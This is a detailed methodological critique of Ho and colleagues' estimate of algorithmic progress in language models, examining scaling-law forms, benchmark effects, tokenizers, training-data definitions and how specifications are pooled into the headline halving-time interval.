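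The remaining difference between Kaplan and Hoffmann is largely one of shape. Kaplan's law is a plain power law, so each doubling of compute lowers the loss by the same 3.3%. Hoffmann's exponents apply only to the part of the loss above E, so the gain from a doubling shrinks as the loss approaches E. For illustration, take an exponent of 0.154 and the E of 1.9 from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues:

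| Loss | Fall per doubling, Hoffmann's form | Fall per doubling, Kaplan's law |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| 2.8 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 2.2 | 1.4% | 3.3% |

Hoffmann's form is steeper than the other law for weak language models and flatter for strong ones. When Ho and colleagues plotted both, the laws diverged strongly below about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and above 10^22 FLOP, but had similar slopes in between.

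Most language models in the dataset used compute roughly within these limits, probably because the dataset is mostly research models from 2012 to 2023, when few groups could afford larger runs and researchers had little reason to publish much smaller ones. The team would need many more models outside this range to tell the two laws apart. The fitted exponents are therefore weak evidence about what happens above 10^22 FLOP, where the largest language models are.

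This explains why the data cannot distinguish Kaplan's law from Hoffmann's. It does not explain why, in the middle of the range, the fitted exponent for compute is lower than both laws imply. The difference matters because a small change in the exponent greatly changes the halving time. If Kaplan's 0.048 were the right exponent for this dataset and physical compute doubled once a year, the preprint's total fall in loss would imply a halving time of about four years instead of 8.7 months. If compute doubled twice a year with the same exponent, larger training runs would explain the whole fall, and there would be no algorithmic progress.

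This calculation is only an illustration, since Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on different text and the dataset also contains many recurrent networks, which may have lower exponents. But the fitted exponents could also be too low because the team had to estimate some parameter counts, and random errors in an input usually push its fitted exponent towards zero. The fit would then attribute some of the benefit of scale to the date, making algorithmic progress look faster than it was.

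Ho and colleagues considered whether their exponents are low because the formula lacks an irreducible loss, E. They gave this little weight because adding E hardly changed the exponents. But the fitted E was close to zero, so adding it could not have changed them much. With a realistic E, the exponents could easily be twice as high. That would bring them closer to Hoffmann's without necessarily changing the halving time, because the time trends would rise in the same proportion. If the exponents are instead low because of errors in the parameter counts, the halving time is too short.

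## Benchmark effects, tokenizers and the definition of training data

Fitting any of these scaling laws requires each language model's loss and the number of tokens D in its training data, but researchers measure both differently from paper to paper. Loss depends on the test text and on how the tokenizer splits it into tokens. D depends on whether researchers count a text once or every time the model reads it. If these practices changed between 2012 and 2023, the time trend includes that change, and the estimated halving time is too short or too long.

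### A constant for each benchmark

Some texts are harder to predict than others. Penn Treebank consists largely of newspaper articles, unlike the two WikiText benchmarks, and each benchmark has its own standard vocabulary and training text, so the same loss represents a different level of performance on each. Pooling the scores would do little harm if papers had used the three benchmarks in the same proportions every year. But if early papers mostly reported one benchmark and later papers another, the difference in difficulty would look like progress.

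A fixed effect deals with this by giving each benchmark its own constant. In the preferred model, the constant in the parameter term is

a = a₀ + a_PTB × x_PTB + a_WT2 × x_WT2

Here x_PTB is 1 for a score on Penn Treebank and 0 for any other score, and x_WT2 is defined the same way for WikiText-2. WikiText-103 is the baseline, so its constant is a₀. The constant b in the data term has the same structure. The fit then estimates the effects of date and scale by comparing models on the same benchmark.

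In the published version, Ho and colleagues estimate b_PTB at 0.190 and b_WT2 at 0.163, while a_PTB and a_WT2 are zero to three decimal places. The b constants are inside an exponential, so they scale the data term, making it 21% larger on Penn Treebank and 18% larger on WikiText-2 than on WikiText-103, at every size and date. For the smallest N and D in the dataset at the reference date, the formula predicts a loss of 4.67 on WikiText-103 and 5.13 on Penn Treebank. The 0.46 gap equals more than four years of algorithmic progress at the 0.105 a year they estimate.

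These estimates are very uncertain. The standard errors, 0.201 for b_PTB and 0.162 for b_WT2, are about as large as the estimates themselves, so the data do not firmly establish that the benchmarks differ. The best evidence of a difference comes from papers that tested on more than one benchmark, which is partly why the team kept extra models from such papers. Including the constants is still the safer choice, because leaving them out assumes that the differences are exactly zero.

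### Separate trends and separate exponents

A fixed effect absorbs only a constant difference between benchmarks. Progress could also have been faster, or extra compute more helpful, on some benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues therefore tried specifications in which other coefficients also differ by benchmark. The table shows each specification's lowest cross-validation error.

| Specification | What differs by benchmark | Coefficients | Halving times | Error, preprint | Error, published version |
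|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 6 | One | 0.0523 | 0.0476 |
| 4 | Time trend in the parameter term | 8 | Three | 0.0511 | 0.0462 |
| 5 | Time trend in the data term | 8 | Three | 0.0500 | 0.0446 |
| 6 | Both time trends | 10 | Three | 0.0502 | 0.0452 |
| 7 | Constants | 10 | One | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| 10 | Constants and both time trends | 14 | Three | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| 11 | Constants, time trends and exponents | 18 | Three | 0.0510 | 0.0440 |

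(An overview chart in the preprint labels specifications 4, 5, 6 and 10 as having separate exponents for each benchmark. According to the formulas in the appendix, they have separate time trends and shared scaling exponents.)

In the preprint, separate constants improved the predictions more than separate trends did. In the published version, which uses corrected data, the order is reversed. Specification 5 has two fewer coefficients than the preferred model and an error about 5% lower, though that difference is within the noise.

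A better reason to distrust specifications 4 to 6 is that they give all three benchmarks the same constants, so they predict the same loss at the reference date for any two models with the same N and D, whatever the benchmark. A lasting difference in difficulty can then only appear as a difference in trend. Suppose that the data term is 21% larger on Penn Treebank and that the typical model dates from six years after the reference date. To match the scores, specification 5 would need to lower the Penn Treebank trend by about 0.032 a year. The published β_year is only 0.038, so Penn Treebank would seem to show almost no progress, and the halving time for data would be more than three years instead of 6.6 months.

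Specification 10 avoids this problem by giving each benchmark its own constant as well as its own trend. But to get one number from it, a forecaster would have to average three growth rates, and the data don't determine how much weight each benchmark should get.

Specification 11 shares no coefficients across benchmarks, so apart from the penalty on large coefficients, it amounts to three separate fits with six coefficients each and about 77 models on average. The preprint's interval for the preferred model implies growth of about 1.4 doublings a year, with a standard error of roughly 0.5. A fit to a third of the models would have a standard error of about 0.8 if the models on each benchmark were equally informative. The 95% interval for each benchmark's growth rate would then include zero, so none of the three halving times would have an upper bound.

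### How tokenizers change perplexity

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units that a language model predicts. A word-level tokenizer treats each word as one token. A sub-word tokenizer can split a rare word into more common pieces, for example "tokenizers" into "token" and "izers". Loss and perplexity are measured per token, so they depend on how many tokens the tokenizer splits the text into.

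Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage of 100 words, and the total loss over the passage is 400. If one model uses 100 word tokens, its loss per token is 4.0 and its perplexity is 55. If the other uses 130 sub-word tokens, its loss per token is 3.1 and its perplexity is 22. The second model's perplexity is 60% lower, although it predicts the passage no better. Even 10% more tokens would lower the perplexity by 30%.

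The size of the vocabulary, the set of tokens a model can predict, also affects the loss. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 9.2 with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and 12.5 with one of 268,000. Word-level benchmarks also replace words outside the vocabulary with a single placeholder, which is usually easier to predict than the rare word it stands for, so a smaller vocabulary means more placeholders and a lower loss.

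### The vocabulary-size test

To check whether tokenizers affect the halving time, Ho and colleagues added a term to the preferred model (specification 19):

L = γ × ln(vocabulary size) + parameter term + data term

The coefficient γ measures how much loss rises with vocabulary size. The new term hardly changed the results.

| Version | Preferred model | With the vocabulary term |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 95% interval | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 8.0 months (4.0 to 17.1) |
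| Published version, 90% interval | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) | 5.5 months (2.6 to 11.8) |

In both versions, its predictions were about as accurate as the preferred model's. The team concludes that tokenization differences do not substantially change the core results.

This test has little power, because vocabulary size hardly varies within a benchmark. Most models have a vocabulary close to the typical size for their benchmark, which is about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. If every model had exactly the typical vocabulary, the new term would add a fixed amount of 9.2γ for Penn Treebank, 10.0γ for WikiText-2 and 12.5γ for WikiText-103. This is equivalent to giving each benchmark its own irreducible loss E, with the ratios between the three fixed in advance. The test therefore largely repeats an earlier check, in which the team fitted a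 free E for each benchmark. That check gave 5.4 months in the published version, almost the same as the 5.5 months here.

Ho and colleagues suggest that the results may have changed so little because the models' vocabularies are similar. This is partly reassuring, since tokenizers cannot distort comparisons between models that use the same one. But the minority of models that use a different one could still bias the trend. If these are mostly recent models with sub-word tokenizers, their losses are lower for a reason unrelated to efficiency, and they also have the most influence on the end of the trend.

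In an experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, Wang and colleagues lowered an LSTM's perplexity by about 30% by giving it a sub-word vocabulary and changing nothing else. This reduced loss by 0.36, equivalent to about 3.4 years of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues expect the switch to sub-word vocabularies to appear in the data as a one-time change that could exaggerate progress starting around the time of GPT, OpenAI's 2018 transformer.

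A one-time change affects the trend in proportion to how many models it applies to. The table shows how removing this effect would alter a measured halving time of 8 months. It assumes that the models are spread evenly over 2012 to 2023, that the change came halfway through and lowered perplexity by 30% without any gain in efficiency, and that the scaling exponents stay fixed.

| Share of later models that switched | False progress per year, in loss | Corrected halving time |
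|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 months |
| A fifth | 0.010 | 9 months |
| All | 0.049 | 15 months |

Since most vocabularies in the dataset are the typical ones, the true effect is probably nearer to 9 months than to 15. Some of the 30% may also be a real improvement, because sub-word models can learn from parts of words and word-level models can't. A direct test would convert every score into loss per word or per character of the original text. This requires each model's token count on the test text, which papers rarely report but researchers can often recompute.

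### Other differences between tests

Papers differ in other details of testing, and Ho and colleagues often could not find out exactly how a paper's test was run. They list the main sources of variation. The years in the table come from converting each effect on perplexity at their estimated rate of about 10% a year.

| Difference | Effect on perplexity | Years of progress | If it became more common over time, measured progress is |
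|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and other high-quality text in the training data | From 8.27 to 5.59 in one model | 3.7 | Too fast |
| Sub-word tokens | About −30% in one model | 3.4 | Too fast |
| Undoing the word-level formatting of WikiText-103 | About −10% | 1.0 | Too fast |
| Longer stride | About +10% | 0.9 | Too slow |

A test text is usually too long for a model to read at once, so testers slide a window along it. The stride is how far the window moves each time. With a long stride, more tokens fall near the start of a window, where the model has little earlier text to use, so perplexity rises. Testers adopted longer strides for larger models to save compute, so the results understate progress.

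The formatting row covers the spaces and symbols that word-level processing leaves in WikiText-103. Removing them makes the text more like ordinary writing. Some models also adapt to the test text during evaluation, which sometimes has a similarly large effect.

The Wikipedia row comes from a 1.3-billion-parameter reimplementation of GPT-3, trained on the same amount of text with and without the additions. Whether the effect counts as a distortion depends on the purpose of the estimate. Choosing better text is algorithmic progress in the broad sense, but Wikipedia helps far more on a Wikipedia benchmark than on most other tasks. The effect is also uneven over time. OpenAI trained GPT-2 without Wikipedia, so its WikiText scores are worse than those of a similar model trained with it.

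Ho and colleagues argue that a 10% yearly fall in perplexity is much larger than changes in test procedures could plausibly explain. This argument is convincing for small changes that happen gradually and partly cancel. It is less convincing for a switch to sub-word tokens or to training data that includes Wikipedia, since either can change measured perplexity at once by more than three years of progress would. A benchmark constant does not correct for such a switch, because it is the same for old and new models.

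### Three ways to count training data

Researchers often train a model on the same text several times, and each complete pass is an epoch. GPT-4 reportedly made two passes over its text and four over its code, while some papers in the dataset report 100 to 1,000 epochs. Ho and colleagues compared three definitions of D:

- **Dataset size** is the number of tokens in the training text, however many times the model reads it. The main estimates use this definition.
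- **Tokens seen** is the dataset size multiplied by the number of epochs. Hoffmann and colleagues used this definition for their scaling law.
- **Tokens seen with diminishing returns** gives repeated passes less weight. Muennighoff and colleagues had found that the benefit of repetition drops significantly after about four epochs.

The choice of definition affects the compute estimate as well as the data. The rule that compute is about 6ND holds when D is tokens seen, because the chips have to process the text again on every pass. Take a recurrent network with 10 million parameters that makes 500 passes over a million tokens. Setting D to the dataset size gives a training compute of 6 × 10^13 FLOP, but the chips performed about 3 × 10^16. All three definitions agree for a model trained on its text in a single pass.

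When a paper did not give the number of epochs, the team tried to calculate it as

epochs = (context length × batch size × training steps) / (tokens in the dataset)

Context length is the number of tokens in each training sequence, and batch size is the number of sequences processed in one step. The number of epochs was unknown for about 90 models in the preprint and 100 in the published version. The team either left these models out or assumed one epoch, a simple form of imputation (filling in missing data).

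The table gives the median halving time for the preferred model with each definition, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Definition of D | Unknown epochs | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | Not needed | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens seen | Left out | 3.5 months (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 months (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen | Assumed to be one | 9.1 months (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 months (−7.3 to 20.2) |
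| Tokens seen, diminishing returns | Left out | 5.7 months (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 months (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Tokens seen, diminishing returns | Assumed to be one | 9.2 months (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 months (2.4 to 16.4) |

Published median halving times range from 1.7 to 6.1 months, which correspond to efficiency gains of 133-fold and 3.9-fold per year. The specification with the 1.7-month median has an interval of −7.3 to 20.2 months. Because this interval includes negative values, the halving time has no upper bound and the specification gives no significant evidence of progress. The negative draws also make the median too short.

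### Why the definition moves the answer

Counting all tokens seen, including repeats, raises D most for models that read a small text many times. These are probably mostly older models trained only on a benchmark's own training text. The change brings their D closer to that of later models, so the growth of data explains less of the fall in loss and the date explains more.

When the preprint measures data as tokens seen and excludes models with unknown epochs, β_data falls from 0.040 to 0.024, because hundreds of repeated passes add many tokens but lower the loss very little. β_year rises from 0.036 to 0.075. Both changes shorten the halving time for data, which falls from 9.2 to 2.7 months.

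Taken literally, these coefficients mean that data efficiency improved 23-fold a year, or about 6 million-fold in five years. The same fit has an α_year of −0.069, which means that effective parameters shrank by 40% a year for a model of fixed size. Neither result is believable. The fit probably attributes too much progress to data and then offsets part of it with a decline in parameter efficiency, which is a good reason to distrust its short combined halving time.

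Leaving out the models with unknown epochs also removes about 40% of the dataset, so the rows marked "left out" differ from the main estimate in both the definition of training data and the sample. Ho and colleagues do not report an estimate that uses dataset size on the smaller sample. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the change from 8.4 to 3.5 months in the preprint comes from the new definition.

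Assuming one epoch for models whose epoch count is unknown keeps them in the sample but can introduce large errors. If a model was actually trained for 100 epochs, its D is too low by a factor of 100. The assumption also makes the three definitions identical for these models, which partly explains why the preprint's estimates of 8.4, 9.1 and 9.2 months are so close.

The agreement between definitions of training data largely disappeared after the data corrections. The median halving time for tokens seen with imputed epochs fell from 9.1 months in the preprint to 1.7 in the published version, while the median for dataset size fell only from 8.4 to 6.1. Ho and colleagues described the results as robust to the definition in the preprint. In the published version, they call the estimates "highly noisy" and suggest that assuming one epoch may be a poor choice for tokens seen.

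The cross-validation results are also inconclusive. Specification 20, which accounts for epochs and assumes one epoch where the number is unknown, has a slightly higher error than the preferred model in the preprint (0.0494 against 0.0486) and a slightly lower one in the published version (0.0456 against 0.0468).

The team defined training data by dataset size for simplicity and considers diminishing returns a feasible alternative. Diminishing returns is the most realistic of the three definitions, since a second pass over a text helps, but less than new text does. It gives a halving time of 5.8 months with imputed epochs and 3.4 months without, so the published evidence on training data suggests a halving time shorter than the headline 8 months. The team could make that evidence much stronger by tracing the missing epoch counts.

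### Models that had already seen the benchmark

A model trained on the test text can achieve a low loss by memorizing it. In the published version, Ho and colleagues classified every model by whether it had been trained on a benchmark's training set and test set. About 85% had been trained on the training set but not the test set, about 2% on neither, and about 13% on both.

They then refitted the preferred model to the 85%. The median halving time was 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6 months, compared with 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) for the full dataset. If models that had seen the test text had made progress look faster than it was, removing them should have lengthened the halving time, but the median fell slightly.

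But the interval widened far more than the loss of 15% of the models would suggest. That loss should widen it by less than a tenth. In terms of growth rates, the 90% interval is about 2.4 times as wide in the subset (0.95 to 7.1 doublings a year) as in the full dataset (1.1 to 3.6). Either the removed models had an unusually large influence on the fit, or the fast bound, which depends on about five of 100 bootstrap draws, is unstable.

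The removed models probably have a large influence on the fit. Developers who train on broad web text that includes Wikipedia are likely to include articles from both the benchmark's training set and its test set. The 13% of models trained on both are therefore likely to include many of the large, recent models, which help the fit separate the effect of scale from that of date. For the same reason, the 85% probably consist mostly of models trained on the benchmark's own text. The refit is then good evidence of rapid progress among those models, but it provides little evidence of how the move to web-scale training affected the estimate.

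### Context length

A model's context length also limits how many earlier tokens it can use to predict the next one. Longer contexts usually lower loss, because a name or topic from several pages earlier can help predict the next word. Typical context lengths grew during the period, and none of the 20 specifications accounts for this growth.

Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of longer contexts on loss separately from the fit. They combined a relation between context length and loss, which Xiong and colleagues had measured for versions of Meta's Llama 2, with rough figures for the growth in context lengths. By this estimate, the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. A similar calculation based on work by Kaplan and colleagues gave similar results.

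If longer contexts account for part of the measured progress, excluding their contribution leaves 40 to 90% of the yearly fall in loss. With the scaling exponents held fixed, a halving time of 8 months becomes 9 to 20 months, and the published version's 6.1 months becomes 7 to 15 months.

The team considers longer contexts a dimension of algorithmic progress. Several recent innovations aim to handle long texts, and context lengths have probably grown substantially since FlashAttention, a faster and more memory-efficient way for a transformer to relate each token to the earlier ones. But part of the growth may come from chips with more memory, which is hardware progress. Longer contexts also require extra computation that the 6ND rule leaves out, so models with long contexts look somewhat more efficient than they are.

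## Combining specifications into one interval

Each choice of formula, benchmark constant or definition of training data gives a different halving time, but an abstract has room for only one estimate and one interval. Ho and colleagues had to decide which estimates to pool and whether to lead with the pooled result. They changed these decisions between the preprint and the published version. Those changes, together with corrected data, widened the headline interval from 5–14 months to 2–22 months.

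### Where the extra width came from

Both versions give a result for the preferred model and another for an aggregate, which pools the bootstrap draws of several specifications.

| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model, 95% | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Preferred model, 90% | not reported | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Aggregate, 95% | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (0.9 to 24.6) |
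| Aggregate, 90% | not reported | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |

The preprint's abstract rounds the preferred model's 95% interval, and the published abstract rounds the aggregate's 90% interval. The body of the preprint already reported a wide interval. With the aggregate, the preprint's abstract would have reported a halving time of about 8 months with a 95% interval of 2 to 18, and with the preferred model, the published abstract would have reported 6 months with an interval of 2 to 15.

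The next table shows the steps from one headline interval to the other. Width is the upper bound divided by the lower bound, because this ratio is the same for halving times and growth rates.

| Step | Interval | Upper bound ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint headline | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 3.2 |
| Report the aggregate instead of the preferred model | 1.5 to 17.6 months | 12 |
| Correct the data and pool more specifications | 0.9 to 24.6 months | 27 |
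| Use 90% bounds instead of 95% | 1.7 to 22.5 months | 13 |

Reporting the aggregate had the largest effect. The third row combines the effects of the data corrections and the additional specifications, because Ho and colleagues do not report the old pool on the corrected data. The corrections alone raised the preferred model's ratio from 3.2 to 6.2, a factor of 1.9. If they raised the old pool's ratio by the same factor, the additional specifications contributed only a further factor of 1.2. Moving to 90% bounds then halved the ratio, so the published headline interval looks narrower than it would in a like-for-like comparison.

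The abstract labels 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 90% interval, but the main text labels it as a 95% interval. The abstract's label is correct. A footnote gives wider ranges of 0.9 to 24.6 months for the aggregate and 2.4 to 14.8 months for the preferred model. The preferred model's range nearly matches the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles in a separate table, so the footnote's ranges are the 95% intervals.

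### What went into the pool

In the preprint, Ho and colleagues pooled the ten combinations of specification and regularization strength with the lowest cross-validation errors. The same specification can appear at several strengths. Judging by the preprint's table of errors, the ten combinations include only five specifications (7, 8, 10, 12 and 15), with specification 10 appearing three times. All five give each benchmark its own constants, so the pool covered a narrow part of the range the team had tried.

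For the published version, they used each specification once, at its best regularization strength, to better represent the uncertainty between specifications. Their chart of the pool shows 13 of the 15 candidates. They left out specification 14, in which only the scaling exponents change over time, because it seemed to approximate a formula with no algorithmic progress. They do not explain why specification 2 is missing.

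Excluding specification 14 matters a great deal for the slow end of the interval. If each specification supplied the same number of draws, specification 14 would have made up 1 in 14, or about 7%, of the pool. If most of its draws showed almost no progress, they would fill the slowest 5% of the pool, and the 90% interval would have an upper bound of many years or none at all. The team also excluded the compute-only formula, partly because its halving time of 1 to 5 months was implausibly short. The pooled interval therefore reflects judgments about plausibility at both ends.

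The paper also leaves the weights unclear. Specifications 4, 5, 6, 10 and 11 have separate time trends for each benchmark, so each gives three halving times. If the team pooled all three, these five specifications would supply more than 60% of the draws.

A standard result in statistics separates the spread of a pool into two parts:

total variance = average variance within specifications + variance between their averages

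The preferred model's published 90% interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.37 in the logarithm of the halving time, or a variance of 0.14. The aggregate interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.79, or a variance of 0.62. If every specification were as precise as the preferred one, differences between specifications would account for about three-quarters of the aggregate variance. The true share could be smaller, because some of the other specifications probably have wider intervals.

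### A tally of the alternatives

Ho and colleagues also varied the preferred model one choice at a time, and the table lists the results. All preprint intervals are 95%. The published intervals are 90%, except those for the preferred model and the four rows on tokens seen, which are 95%.

| Estimate | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
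| Aggregate | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Calculated by optimal scaling | 8.6 (4.5 to 14.5) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| With a vocabulary term | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) |
| With an irreducible loss | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) |
| Likelihood with correlation within papers | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) |
| Tokens seen, unknown epochs left out | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
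| Tokens seen, one epoch assumed | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Diminishing returns, unknown epochs left out | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Diminishing returns, one epoch assumed | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |
| Trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text | not reported | 5.7 (1.7 to 12.6) |
| Non-transformers only | 8.8 (−30.6 to 34.8) | no median (−11.7 to 8.0) |
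| Total compute only | about 1 to 5, no median | about 1 to 5, no median |

The count includes every refit of the preferred model that changes a term, the treatment of errors, the definition of data or the sample, provided the team reports an interval. It excludes the aggregate because that contains the preferred model, optimal scaling because it converts the same fitted coefficients by another route, and the compute-only formula because it has no median or interval. This leaves eight alternatives in the preprint and nine in the published version. Each is compared with the preferred model's interval at the same confidence level, and a negative bound is taken as a sign that the interval includes the possibility of no progress.

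| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Medians outside the preferred model's interval | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Intervals wider than the preferred model's, by ratio of bounds | 8 of 8 | 9 of 9 |
| Intervals that include no progress | 1 of 8 | 2 of 9 |

The medians support the team's description of the alternatives as consistent with the main result, but this is a weak test because the preferred model's published 95% interval is so wide. It covers yearly gains from less than 2-fold to 32-fold, so even a median halving time of 3.0 months falls inside it. Two published medians would fall outside the 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

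The widths are more informative. Some of the widening is unavoidable, because extra coefficients and smaller samples both reduce precision. But assuming one epoch for models whose epoch count is unknown keeps the same sample and the same number of coefficients, and the intervals still widen. Every refit in both versions has a wider interval than the preferred model, so leading with the preferred model, as the preprint did, presents the most precise result available. (If width means months instead of a ratio, one published alternative is narrower, with a range of 0.9 to 10.9 months.)

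### Why the published alternatives fall below 8 months

In the preprint, four of the eight alternative medians are above the preferred model's and four are below. In the published version, all eight reported medians are below the preferred model's 6.1 months, and so also below the 8-month headline.

The simplest reason is that all eight are variations on specification 7. When the corrected data shortened that specification's halving time from 8.4 to 6.1 months, their halving times shortened too. They share its time trends and nearly all its data, so eight medians below 8 months are much weaker evidence than eight separate studies would be.

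The headline halving time stayed at 8 months because Ho and colleagues switched to the aggregate estimate, whose median hardly changed. The preferred model's halving time was longer than the aggregate's in the preprint but is shorter in the published version, so other specifications must pull the published median up. The paper plots the estimates for each specification but has no table of medians, so it does not show which ones are responsible.

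Specifications 4 to 6 are plausible causes, since the preprint's pool of ten did not include them. They give all benchmarks the same constants, which can make a difference in difficulty look like slow progress on one benchmark. If they are the cause, the published 7.5 months comes partly from specifications with a known weakness, and about 6 months would be a better summary of the corrected data. But specification 5 predicts left-out losses better than the preferred model, so its weakness alone doesn't justify ignoring it.

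Choosing between the aggregate and the preferred model makes a large difference over long periods. Ho and colleagues use the aggregate to estimate a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023. The same calculation with the preferred model's 6.1-month halving time gives a gain of about 210,000-fold.

### Implausibly fast estimates

The aggregate's lower 95% bound of 0.9 months implies 13.3 halvings a year, or about a 10,000-fold efficiency gain. At that rate, a training run that needed 10^22 FLOP would need about 10^10 three years later, which an ordinary laptop can do in less than a second. No developer has achieved gains close to this. The 133-fold yearly gain at the 90% bound is also hard to believe as an average over a decade.

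In a footnote, Ho and colleagues express scepticism about such values and refer to another section for a fuller explanation, but the section number is missing.

The fast estimates probably reflect the fitting more than algorithmic progress. A resample in which β_data happens to be close to zero gives an enormous growth rate. The published interval is consistent with this explanation, since the aggregate's median is 1.6 doublings a year with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 13.3, so nearly all of the spread is on the fast side. Some fast draws could also come from resamples in which models got worse, because the numerical procedure that the team needs for specification 15 returns a halving time of about zero in such cases.

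An analyst could remove the implausible draws, since nobody thinks that compute requirements fell 10,000-fold a year. But cutting only the fast end makes progress look slower. Dropping the fastest 5% of the published pool would raise the median halving time from 7.5 to about 7.8 months. The lower 90% bound would rise from 1.7 to about 2.3 months, assuming the logarithms of the faster draws roughly follow a normal distribution. The yearly gain at that bound would fall from 133-fold to about 36-fold. An analyst who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could therefore put the fast end of the interval almost anywhere.

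Keeping every draw avoids this problem and shows how little the dataset rules out. But readers may then treat the fast bound as a forecast, even though the researchers who produced it doubt it.

A better filter would use a rule chosen in advance and apply it to the inputs instead of the halving times. For instance, the analyst could discard resamples whose scaling exponents contradict laboratory experiments, whether the resulting halving time is short or long. This works only if the exponents are comparable. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute is more than twice the preferred model's in the published version, so a strict filter based on Kaplan's law would reject the preferred fit.

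Until researchers agree on such a rule, it is safest to keep all the draws in the main interval, correct any negative draws that ended up at the fast end, and report a filtered interval beside the main one.

### Ways to weight specifications

The published aggregate joins the lists of estimates from different specifications. If the lists have the same length, every specification has equal weight. This method is easy to explain and does not depend on small differences in fit, but the result depends on which specifications the researchers happened to include. Suppose five specifications give halving times of 5, 6, 7, 12 and 14 months, so the median is 7. If a researcher adds three slight variations of the fourth, all giving 12 months, the median becomes 12, although the data have not changed.

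Another approach gives more weight to specifications that predict left-out models well. If prediction errors are normal and the n language models are independent, a natural weight is

weight ∝ (cross-validation error)^(−n/2)

With n = 230, the exponent is −115, so small differences in error produce large differences in weight. This rule, applied to the lowest errors of the 15 candidates in the preprint, gives specification 10 about 27% of the weight and the preferred model 22%. In the published version, specification 10 gets 98% and the preferred model less than 0.001%.

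This weighting is far too confident. The gap between the two published errors could be noise, and it depends on the regularization strength. Specification 10 has an error of 0.0422 at a strength of 0.0025 and 0.0464 at 0.005. Language models from the same paper are also not independent, so the effective sample size is below 230. The rule also puts nearly all the weight on a specification with a separate halving time for each benchmark, so it would not produce a single number. Predictive weights would be more useful if researchers first measured the uncertainty in the scores, for example by resampling whole papers.

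Bayesian model averaging weights each specification by the probability that it is correct, given the data:

P(specification | data) ∝ P(data | specification) × P(specification)

The last term is the prior, the probability an analyst gives the specification before seeing the data. The term before it averages the fit over all the coefficient values the analyst considered possible, so it penalizes specifications that fit well only with finely tuned coefficients. In a common approximation, each extra coefficient must raise the likelihood of the data by a factor of √n (about 15 for 230 models) to offset this penalty. Specification 10 has four more coefficients than the preferred specification, so its likelihood would need to be about 53,000 times as high.

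The method's main advantage here is that analysts can include outside evidence openly. A prior that makes scaling exponents near zero unlikely would reduce the weight of the 0.9-month draws without an arbitrary cut-off. But the results can depend heavily on the priors, and the method assumes one of the specifications is true. If all are wrong, for example because laboratories differ in the quality of their algorithms, the weights can still concentrate on one and give a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

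### Showing every result

A specification curve shows the separate results before anyone combines them. Researchers estimate the effect with every reasonable specification and plot the estimates in order of size. A panel below the plot marks the choices behind each estimate, showing which choices go with high or low values. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson set out the method in *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020). They require each specification to be a sensible and statistically valid test of the question, and not to duplicate another. When they applied the method to a study claiming that hurricanes with female names kill more people, few of the reasonable specifications produced a significant effect.

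A researcher can also test all the specifications jointly by creating artificial datasets in which the effect is absent, running every specification on each, and checking how often the results are as strong as the real ones. For halving times, this would test whether algorithms improved at all, which few people doubt, but it would not determine whether the halving time is 4 months or 12.

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues proposed a related method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They repeat the analysis on every reasonable version of the dataset, varying choices made while preparing the data, such as which cases to exclude and how to define categories. When they applied this method to a study linking women's fertility to their religious and political attitudes, the conclusions depended heavily on those choices.

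This approach suits halving times well, because the definition of training data moves the estimate as much as the formula does. Ho and colleagues already have part of a specification curve, since they plot the estimates of 13 specifications above a table of the choices in each. But they vary the data only for the preferred model, one choice at a time. A full analysis could combine:

- 15 formulas
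- 5 ways to count training data
- 2 ways to treat models from the same paper
- 2 choices about irreducible loss
- 2 choices about the vocabulary term
- 3 samples (all models, models that had not seen the test text, and non-transformers)

That makes 1,800 combinations, of which the published paper covers little more than 1%. Running 100 bootstrap draws for each would take 180,000 fits, about nine times as many as the cross-validation. Some combinations would be redundant or fail to fit, but the rest would show how the choices interact. For example, using the likelihood method or counting tokens with diminishing returns shortens the published halving time, but nobody has reported the effect of doing both.

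The main objection to specification curves, multiverse analyses and equal-weight pools is that their specifications are not a random sample of the possible ones. Researchers choose them because they are familiar, easy to fit or suggested by earlier work. If 80% of the specifications give a halving time below 8 months, the probability that the true halving time is below 8 months need not be 80%. A researcher could change the 80% share by adding more formulas of one kind.

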